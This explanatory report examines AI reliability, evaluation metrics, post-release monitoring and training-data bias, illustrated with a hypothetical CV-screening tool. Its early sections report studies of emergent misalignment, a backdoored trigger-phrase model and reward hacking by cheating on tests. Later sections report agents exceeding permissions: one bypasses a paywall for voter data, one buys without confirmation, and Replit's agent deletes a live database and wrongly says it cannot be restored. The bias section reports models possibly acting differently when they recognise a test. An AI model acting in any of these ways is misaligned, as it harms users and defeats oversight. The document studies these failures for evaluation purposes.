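Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were what the researchers called misaligned. Some proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

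Two comparisons helped to narrow down the cause. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. A model fine-tuned on the same insecure code also did not become misaligned when users in the training conversations had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the result. The misalignment apparently depended on the impression that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user.

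A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, supports this reading. The team compared activity inside models before and after such training and found internal patterns that correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" pattern that grew stronger in the misaligned models. Strengthening this pattern in a normal model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in a misaligned model made them rarer. On this account, the training made a harmful character more active in general, whereas developers might have expected it to change only how the model wrote code. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

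*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, reports a similar effect in training closer to commercial practice. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem, also began to misbehave in other ways. When the training instructions presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

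These experiments show why it is risky to test a fine-tuned model only on the task it was trained for. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that became misaligned only when the request contained a particular trigger phrase. Tests without the phrase would have missed the problem. The provider of the CV tool fine-tuned its model on past hiring decisions, which are very different from sabotaged code, and the experiments do not show that such training would make the model malicious.

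### Long chains of actions

Small error rates add up when a system has to take many steps. If a task has 100 independent steps and a single failure ruins it, a 99% success rate per step gives about a 37% chance of completing the task (0.99^100). A 99.9% success rate per step gives about a 90% chance.

The calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and repair their errors. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and correct the faulty line. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten of these errors before they do harm, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 37% to about 90%. If it repairs only half of them, that chance is about 61%.

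Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never fails on nine tasks out of ten, but fails on a tenth of the steps in the remaining one. Its average success rate per step is still 99%, yet it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, because all its errors fall in the same tenth of tasks. This clustering would not make failures easier to predict for a user who cannot tell which tasks are hard.

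Other kinds of dependence make matters worse. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, although models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this. Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their error rates would understate the chance that both fail.

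The causes of variation described above also have larger effects in long tasks. Hydari and Iqbal describe how one different token can change an agent's search query, which changes the results it receives and therefore what it does next. Fixing the seed cannot prevent this if a web page or database changes between runs.

Repairing an error afterward helps little when the action is hard to undo or breaks a rule as soon as it happens. In *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, the model had taken the data on its own. Rabanser and colleagues mention that OpenAI's Operator agent once made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

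The best-known case involves Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software. In July 2025, as Business Insider and Tom's Hardware reported, the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to the investor Jason Lemkin, who was trying out the product and had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent's messages then wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. This separation limits the damage the agent can do but does not make its actions easier to predict.

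## How unpredictability is measured

Most tests of AI systems report accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right. Accuracy alone does not show how predictable a system's errors are. For example, two CV-screening tools could each judge 90% of applications correctly, while one always misjudges the same unusual careers and the other misjudges different applicants on every run. A recruiter can learn to check unusual careers by hand, but cannot catch the second tool's errors this way.

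Rabanser and colleagues designed twelve metrics for reliability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They surveyed how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems whose failures can kill people, and based the metrics on four recurring concerns. A reliable system behaves the same way each time (consistency), keeps working when conditions change (robustness), gives warning when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited damage when it does fail (safety). Their definition of "predictability" is narrower than the one in the ISO technical report, because it covers only how well a system's stated confidence matches its results.

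### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, testers run each task several times under identical conditions. If *T* is the number of tasks and *p*ₜ is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed, the score is

outcome consistency = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

The employer can measure the CV tool's consistency without knowing who deserved an interview by counting each pass to interview as a success. An application that passes in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Passing in four runs gives a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and passing in three gives 0.04. An even split would score 0. Five runs give only a rough estimate, since an application with a 90% chance of passing each run will pass all five 59% of the time and score 1.

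Older figures for outcome consistency are unreliable. Princeton researchers report on their public results page, *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that an error in their first preprint gave a score of 0 to every task whose runs did not all pass or all fail. An application that passed four times out of five therefore looked as inconsistent as one that passed three times. The post *New Paper*, which announced the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected scores, averaged over two sets of tests, run from 0.55 to 0.87, though the team has also added newer models.

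Researchers distinguish between succeeding at least once in *k* tries, written pass@*k*, and succeeding every time, written pass^*k*. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each run and the runs are independent, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight tries, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight (0.9⁸). If it instead always fails on the same tenth of tasks and succeeds on the rest, it succeeds in all eight tries on 90% of tasks. Pass^*k* is the more relevant measure for a customer-service agent, which has to succeed with every customer, whereas a sales demonstration needs only one success.

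For agents, Rabanser and colleagues also compare the steps taken in different runs. One metric compares how often each type of action occurs, and another compares the order of the actions. A coding agent might always read files, edit them and run tests, but in a different order each time, which makes its work harder to review. A further metric measures how much the cost varies. In one of their examples, the same request uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next, so the customer cannot plan a budget.

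### Robustness

To measure sensitivity to wording, testers rephrase each request. Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the reworded requests with accuracy on the originals:

prompt robustness = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on original requests, 1)

Suppose the CV tool agrees with a panel of expert recruiters on 80 of 100 test applications, and on 72 after the employer rewords the instruction. Its prompt robustness is 72/80, or 0.9.

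The formula compares averages, so changes that cancel out do not affect the score. If the new wording turned ten right decisions into wrong ones and ten wrong decisions into right ones, the score would be 1 even though 20 applicants received a different result. An employer should therefore also count how many decisions changed.

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about Paris began "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" They also changed the format of the data that agents received, for example by replacing "14:00:00" with "2:00 PM", and measured the effect on accuracy in the same way.

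To test how agents cope with technical failures, researchers injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agents' tool calls. Most models scored close to 1, but the test may have been milder than the 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten would remain after three retries, so an agent would see a failure in roughly 2% of its calls.

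### Confidence and success

A system that makes mistakes is easier to use safely if its confidence is lower where mistakes are more likely. After each agent finished a task, Rabanser and colleagues asked it to rate its confidence in the result from 0 to 100. They chose this simple method because companies that sell access to leading models usually do not show customers the models' internal probabilities.

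Take five applications on which the CV tool has stated its confidence and an expert panel has judged the decisions.

| Application | Stated confidence | Decision | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | right | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 85% | right | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 70% | wrong | 0.4900 |
| 4 | 60% | right | 0.1600 |
| 5 | 50% | wrong | 0.2500 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual success, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Testers sort the *N* results into bins by confidence. If bin *j* holds *n*ⱼ results with average confidence *c*ⱼ and accuracy *a*ⱼ, then

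calibration error = Σⱼ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × |*a*ⱼ − *c*ⱼ|

and the calibration score is 1 minus this error. Put applications 1 and 2 in a high-confidence bin and the other three in a low-confidence bin. In the high bin the average confidence is 90% and the accuracy 100%, a gap of 0.10. In the low bin the average confidence is 60% and the accuracy 33%, a gap of 0.27. Weighted by the size of each bin, the error is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.27 = 0.20, and the score is 0.80.

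Good calibration does not guarantee that confidence is useful for any single decision. A tool that stated 70% for every application and got 70% of them right would be perfectly calibrated, but a recruiter could not tell which decisions to check. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates successes from failures (this has nothing to do with discrimination against people). Testers pair every success with every failure and compute

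discrimination = pairs in which the success has the higher confidence / all pairs

Pairing each of three right decisions with each of two wrong ones gives six pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. Random confidence ratings would score about 0.5.

The Brier score, which takes both qualities into account, uses the squared gap between the confidence *c*ᵢ and the outcome *y*ᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

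Brier score = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

The five squared errors average 0.185, so the tool scores 0.815. Many textbooks report the average error itself, in which case lower is better.

All three metrics require someone to know which decisions were right. Measuring consistency does not require this, so it is much easier in hiring, where an employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. To use the three metrics, the employer has to rely on a substitute for that knowledge, such as the expert panel, whose members may be wrong or biased.

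### Bounded harm

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the violations are. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity. The safety score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity weight)

According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of simulated airline customer service cases. The violations had an average weight of 0.6, so the model's safety score is 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

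The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. But the safety score is also an average, so this agent would score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to use the agent would have to look at the worst violations individually.

### Results for fifteen models

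Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), GAIA and τ-bench. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Their protocol was to run each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allows it.

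The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, using the Brier score for predictability. The table shows results from Princeton's tracker for four of the models, averaged over both benchmarks.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 46.7% | 71.1% | 80.0% |
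| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The researchers conclude that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Overall reliability rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, but nearly all of that rise came from the Brier score. The average of the consistency metrics was 0.72 for both models.

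Even the better calibration may partly be a by-product of accuracy. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right on 20% of tasks has a calibration score of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.35. If a later version still always states 90% but is right on 80% of tasks, the scores rise to 0.90 and 0.83, although it is no better at recognising its own mistakes. Discrimination is a better test of that ability. GPT-5.5 did improve on it, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.54, little better than chance. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found no clear improvement in discrimination across model generations, and some of the newest models did worse.

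Outcome consistency also needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that fails at nearly everything gets the same result nearly every time. This is largely why Claude 3 Haiku scored higher on outcome consistency than GPT-5.5. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a task in more ways.

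Measured consistency also depends on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the overall consistency score is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. The airline agent in τ-bench has a short list of possible actions, whereas a web search in GAIA can proceed in many ways. Rewording a request also hurt performance more on GAIA. A reliability score may therefore be a poor guide for an employer whose task is different from the one tested.

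The compliance scores show that rule violations became much rarer. Most of the remaining violations on τ-bench involved wrong amounts of money, such as an incorrect refund.

Faults in a benchmark can distort these results. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A wrong answer key makes a model that is confident and correct look overconfident. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, the calibration of Gemini 2.5 Pro is 0.56 on the original tasks and 0.77 on the checked ones. But with only 26 tasks, one task can move outcome consistency by almost 0.04, so small differences between models mean little. The team also found that agents could get the correct answers to GAIA from a stored file or copies on the web, and blocked access to both for the final version.

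In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results do not show whether the more capable models released after it are more reliable.

### Limits and objections

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give different results. An LLM judged the violations, and it can make mistakes. Running the models at temperature zero probably makes them look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperatures some tasks require.

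The researchers also argue that their metrics could have exposed, before release, the weaknesses behind several well-known failures, including Replit's agent deleting Jason Lemkin's database and New York City's chatbot giving illegal advice. This is plausible, but they made the judgement in hindsight and did not run the metrics on those systems.

Measuring reliability separately from accuracy gives a buyer more information when choosing between similar models. In Rabanser and colleagues' data, three models with accuracy between 49% and 53% have overall reliability scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80. However, the six most accurate models on the tracker are also the six most reliable, which gives some support to the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, so separate measurement is unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model, which would always be consistent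 and could truthfully state 100% confidence every time. They reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

Another objection is that people do not always want consistency. A brainstorming tool that offered the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that can try several routes may cope better with obstacles. The researchers answer that users can reweight the metrics or leave some out. This is reasonable for an organisation choosing a tool for its own use, but it also lets a seller pick the weights that make its product look good. Reporting each metric separately avoids this problem. The objection is weak in hiring, because an applicant's chance of an interview should not depend on which run the employer happened to use.

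### Monitoring after release

A test before release cannot cover later changes in the applicants, the provider's model or the documents it draws on. Organisations therefore keep measuring while a system is in use, and EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to do so.

Drift statistics compare recent data with data from an earlier period. A common one, the population stability index, began in credit scoring. Analysts divide the scores into bands and compare each band's earlier share *p*ᵢ with its recent share *q*ᵢ:

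index = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores 70 or more, and compares two rounds of 1,000 applicants.

| Score | First round | Latest round | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 50% | 60% | 0.018 |
| 50–69 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 70–100 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |

The index is 0.087, although the number of interviews has fallen from 200 to 100. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so the employer might see no problem if it checks only the index. It should also directly track the outcome it cares about.

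Frequent checks bring false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce two or three a year even if nothing changes. Pan and colleagues recommend sequential methods, which are designed for data that arrives continuously, but warn that simple versions assume successive observations are independent, when often they are not.

A drift statistic cannot show whether the tool or the applicants have changed. A canary test can help to distinguish the two. The employer sends the same set of CVs to the tool at regular intervals and compares the results. If the decisions on these CVs change, a change in applicants cannot be the cause. The employer needs to run each CV several times at the start so that it does not mistake ordinary inconsistency for a change in the model.

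A larger set is more likely to reveal a change. If an update alters 1% of decisions, a typical set of 100 CVs has a 63% chance of including at least one that changes, and a set of 300 has a 95% chance. Borderline CVs are especially useful because their results change most easily. A canary test still covers only what its designers thought to include, and OpenAI missed the flattery in GPT-4o because its checks had a gap of this kind.

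Providers and deployers can also count incidents, such as wrongful rejections or unauthorised purchases. Pan and colleagues point out that calculating a rate also requires a record of the amount of use, for example in decisions, hours of work or calls to tools. A tool with 20 known errors in 10,000 decisions has a lower error rate than one with 10 in 1,000, even though its count is twice as high. Rabanser and colleagues propose shared databases like those in aviation, with a standard record of each failure's cause, severity and circumstances.

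A clean record is weak evidence of reliability when a system has had little use. If the CV tool has made 1,000 independent decisions without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. This calculation also assumes that someone would have noticed any serious error. Rejected applicants rarely see how the tool scored them, so the count would miss many wrongful rejections.

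## How training data makes a system biased

Training data may cause a system to wrongly reject members of one group more often than members of another. The data may record past discrimination, contain too few examples of a group, or measure the wrong thing. Even if the developer deletes the information about who belongs to a group, other details may reveal it. The system's own decisions can also become training data for its next version.

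### Past discrimination in the labels

Each training example has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, such as a manager's decision on a CV. Suppose the provider's records cover 600 men (group A) and 400 women (group B) who were equally well qualified, and that managers invited 300 of the men (50%) and 100 of the women (25%). A model that predicts these decisions accurately therefore has to give women lower scores.

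*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) points to similar problems elsewhere. Credit-scoring models predict outcomes related to income, so they reflect inequalities in jobs and pay. Policing models predict recorded crime, which depends partly on who the police watch most closely.

### Why deleting the sex column is not enough

Deleting the sex column before training does not remove the bias if another column is a proxy for sex, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for it. Suppose the records also show who has taken a career break, but the managers ignored this and invited half of the men and a quarter of the women, with or without a break.

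| | Men | Women | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 60 | 240 | 90 of 300 (30%) |
| No career break | 540 | 160 | 310 of 700 (44%) |

Because most of the people with career breaks are women, applicants with a break are less likely to be invited. A model trained without the sex column therefore predicts a 30% chance of an invitation for applicants with a break and 44% for the rest. If a similar group applies and the employer interviews everyone with a predicted chance above 40%, it interviews 540 of the 600 men (90%) and 160 of the 400 women (40%). The gap is 50 percentage points, twice the managers' gap of 25.

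Deleting the column did reduce the bias, since a model that knew each applicant's sex would have passed every man and no women at this cut-off. But a real CV contains many more clues to sex, such as first names, sports and membership of women's organisations, and the better these predict sex in combination, the less the deletion helps.

### Feedback from earlier decisions

The provider might later retrain the tool on the tool's own decisions. In the example, the tool invited everyone without a career break and nobody with one. The invitation rates of these two groups differed by 14 percentage points in the managers' records, but they differ by 100 in the new records. The next version would learn an absolute rule from what began as a weak pattern.

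Using job performance as the label solves only part of the problem, because the employer has performance records only for the people it hired. Predictive policing has a similar problem. If police send more patrols to a district with more recorded crime, they will probably record more crime there, even if the true rate is the same as elsewhere. An employer can weaken this feedback between past decisions and new data by also interviewing a random sample of the people the tool would reject.

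### Medical cost as a proxy for medical need

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. The researchers compared the algorithm's risk scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

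The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

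The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs without using race, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly equal costs. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. The researchers mention barriers such as transport and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and doctors' prejudices as possible reasons. More data would not have fixed the bias, because even a more accurate prediction of costs would have underestimated Black patients' needs.

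To test the effect of the label, the team trained three new models on the same patients, again without race. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was less suited to a health system that mainly wants to control spending, because its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

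The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost. With the original label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients at equal risk scores. The new label reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Too few examples of a group

Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. If a group makes up 5% of the data and the model is wrong about half of its members, overall accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points.

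*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed how an average can hide such errors. The study tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
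| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Results for women as a whole, or for darker-skinned people as a whole, would have understated the problem. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces but more than 60% of each system's errors.

The companies did not disclose their training data, so the study could not prove that a shortage of examples caused the errors. It did find that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two public collections of faces that researchers used for testing. Poor photographs were another possible cause, since default camera settings often suit lighter skin. But the pattern was much the same among the South African politicians alone, whose photographs had consistent lighting and poses.

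Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. At Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, it was 31.4% and 22.5%. This suggests that companies can reduce such errors, and that public criticism of some companies does not necessarily lead others to do so. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender classification.

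### How language models become biased

An LLM learns the associations in its initial training text, much of which comes from the web. Buolamwini and Gebru recall an early example from Word2Vec, an older method that turns words into numbers based on the words around them. A program built on it completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) cite an earlier study which found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended pain treatment differently depending on the patient's race and gender. Developers had not yet trained those models on human ratings, so Young and Matthews take the result as evidence that a model can learn such differences from text alone.

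Developers then train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. This can add the raters' prejudices to the model. If raters mark down prejudiced answers, the training can reduce bias, or overcorrect and bias the model in the other direction. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found signs that such training hides bias without removing it. They gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to the model Gemma-3-12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. The model's decisions showed no racial gap, but its internal activity still differed between the groups. When the researchers strengthened that difference, many decisions changed.

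Fine-tuning can then bring the bias back. Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately made a model consistently biased by adjusting only a tiny part of it. The provider of the CV tool could do something similar by accident if it fine-tunes a fair model on the decisions of unfair managers.

### Tests that change only the name or group

Researchers first tested human employers for bias using pairs of applications that differed only in a sign of the applicant's group, such as a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied this method to 14 models, with 24,024 pairs of CVs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved applicants with typically White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names. A field experiment with large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points between applicants to the same employer.

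None of the 13 models from 2024 or later showed a statistically significant preference for White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The researchers suggest that changes to the training that follows the web-text stage reversed the bias. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and only one of their models was from before 2024.

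Results can differ between hiring tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. The average estimate was higher for men in every model, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. But the men's versions also contained words such as "decisive", while the women's versions contained words such as "empathetic". When these descriptions were identical, the man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models if the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four if it described a senior expert.

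The largest gaps in these studies come from lending. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) turned real US mortgage applications into 8,373 pairs with the same personal finances. In each pair, one version gave figures for a neighbourhood with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, and the other for a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar income level. Three of four small open models rejected the first version significantly more often. The biggest gap was in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B rejected 54.7% of applications with figures for mainly Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of the same applications with figures for White ones.

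Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it rejected both versions, it usually gave more reasons for rejecting the one from the minority neighbourhood. An audit of decisions alone would have missed this. In the hiring study, Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model did, so the same model can favour different groups depending on the task and on how the input signals race.

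Medical results are mixed too. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), Young and Matthews gave five models descriptions based on real emergency patients and changed the patient's name and sex in 9,346 of them. The urgency rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, so their direction is more informative than their frequency. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse, while Nemotron-3-Super, whose ratings changed most often, rated the man less urgent slightly more often.

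Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups. In *New Model, Old Risks?* (2025), Omar, Agbareia and colleagues later tested GPT-5 and found no improvement over GPT-4o.

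Young and Matthews found much less bias in their pain study. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, stating the patient's race and sex or suggesting them through a name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference. Ratings of pain were nearly identical across groups. The results for strong painkillers were less precise, and the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

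Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, also found no clear bias when they changed names in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Being first in a list of candidates mattered about as much as the largest difference between groups.

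A model may recognise such a test and behave unusually well. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what an undisguised test was for, 89% of the answers mentioned fairness or bias. They therefore also ran a test that hid the comparison among candidates of differing quality. Only 2% of the answers about this test mentioned fairness or bias, and they still found no clear bias. The hidden test could rule out a small penalty in hiring, but not in lending or emergency medicine.

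These studies are good evidence that not all LLMs follow the old pattern of favouring White and male names, but much weaker evidence that any particular product is fair, because the results vary with the model, the task and the way a person's group appears in the input. An employer also needs to test indirect uses, such as summarising CVs for a person to read. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million CV summaries by four models. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the praise and criticism sometimes differed, which could influence the reader.

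### Remedies and their costs

A provider can correct the data before training by weighting the applicants. In the career-break example, managers invited 40% of all applicants. If sex had made no difference, they would have invited 160 women instead of 100, so the provider counts each invited woman as 160/100, or 1.6 people. The same calculation gives a weight of 0.8 to rejected women and invited men, and 1.2 to rejected men. The weighted invitation rate is then 40% for both sexes, and for applicants with and without a career break, so the model no longer learns to penalise breaks.

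Reweighting requires the provider to know each past applicant's sex, which it may not have recorded. It also assumes that the two groups were equally qualified, and would erase a real difference if there was one. Heavy weights on a few people make the results less stable, and reweighting cannot supply information about people missing from the data. Collecting more examples can provide that information, but it costs money and may intrude on privacy.

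Another option is to change what training rewards. The provider can have the software minimise

prediction error + λ × |average score of group A − average score of group B|

where λ sets how much the gap counts. Without the second term, the average predicted chance in the example is 43% for men and 36% for women. A large λ forces the model to ignore career breaks, which closes the gap. If breaks really did predict performance, the tool would lose useful information. But the provider measures accuracy against the managers' decisions, so part of any apparent loss is simply the model no longer copying their discrimination. The provider also has to choose λ and a measure of fairness, and different measures can conflict.

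The employer can also adjust the cut-offs after training. To interview 200 people, it could take the top 20% of each group, 120 from group A and 80 from group B. This takes little effort and does not require access to the model. However, it treats individuals unequally, because someone from group A with a score of 68 might not get an interview while someone from group B with 64 does. US law forbids employers to use different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests.

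The simplest remedy for bias in an LLM is to instruct it to be fair, but this is unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues tried three such instructions, including one that told the model to ignore the neighbourhood's demographics. None consistently reduced the gaps, and some made them larger. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer. The resulting gap of up to 12 percentage points favoured Black and female candidates.

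Removing the patient's name, sex and age from the input worked better in *EQUITRIAGE*. The share of pairs in which Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, about the level of its ordinary inconsistency. Its agreement with human ratings fell by 2.3% relative to the original level. Age and sex can matter medically, so a hospital would need to check whether removing them causes serious errors for some patients, even though the average loss is small.

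### Data or design

Many of the developers' own choices affect how biased a system is, although the term "training-data bias" can suggest that they merely inherited the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group by changing the label, with the same patients and the same training method. Buolamwini and Gebru criticised face-classification companies for fixing the cut-off between "male" and "female", so that customers could not choose which errors to reduce. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking five models to reason step by step made four of them more sensitive to the patient's sex.

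Data and design usually both contribute to bias. In the career-break example, the cut-off doubled a gap that would not have existed if the managers had treated men and women equally. A provider should therefore not assume that more data will fix a biased system, and should also test other labels, cut-offs and instructions.

### Comparison with human decisions

Defenders of a biased system can argue that it may still be fairer than the people it replaces. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and little change over time. Several newer models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* had smaller racial gaps than the human employers in the comparable field experiment. A provider can also test a model thousands of times and change it, which is much harder to do with managers.

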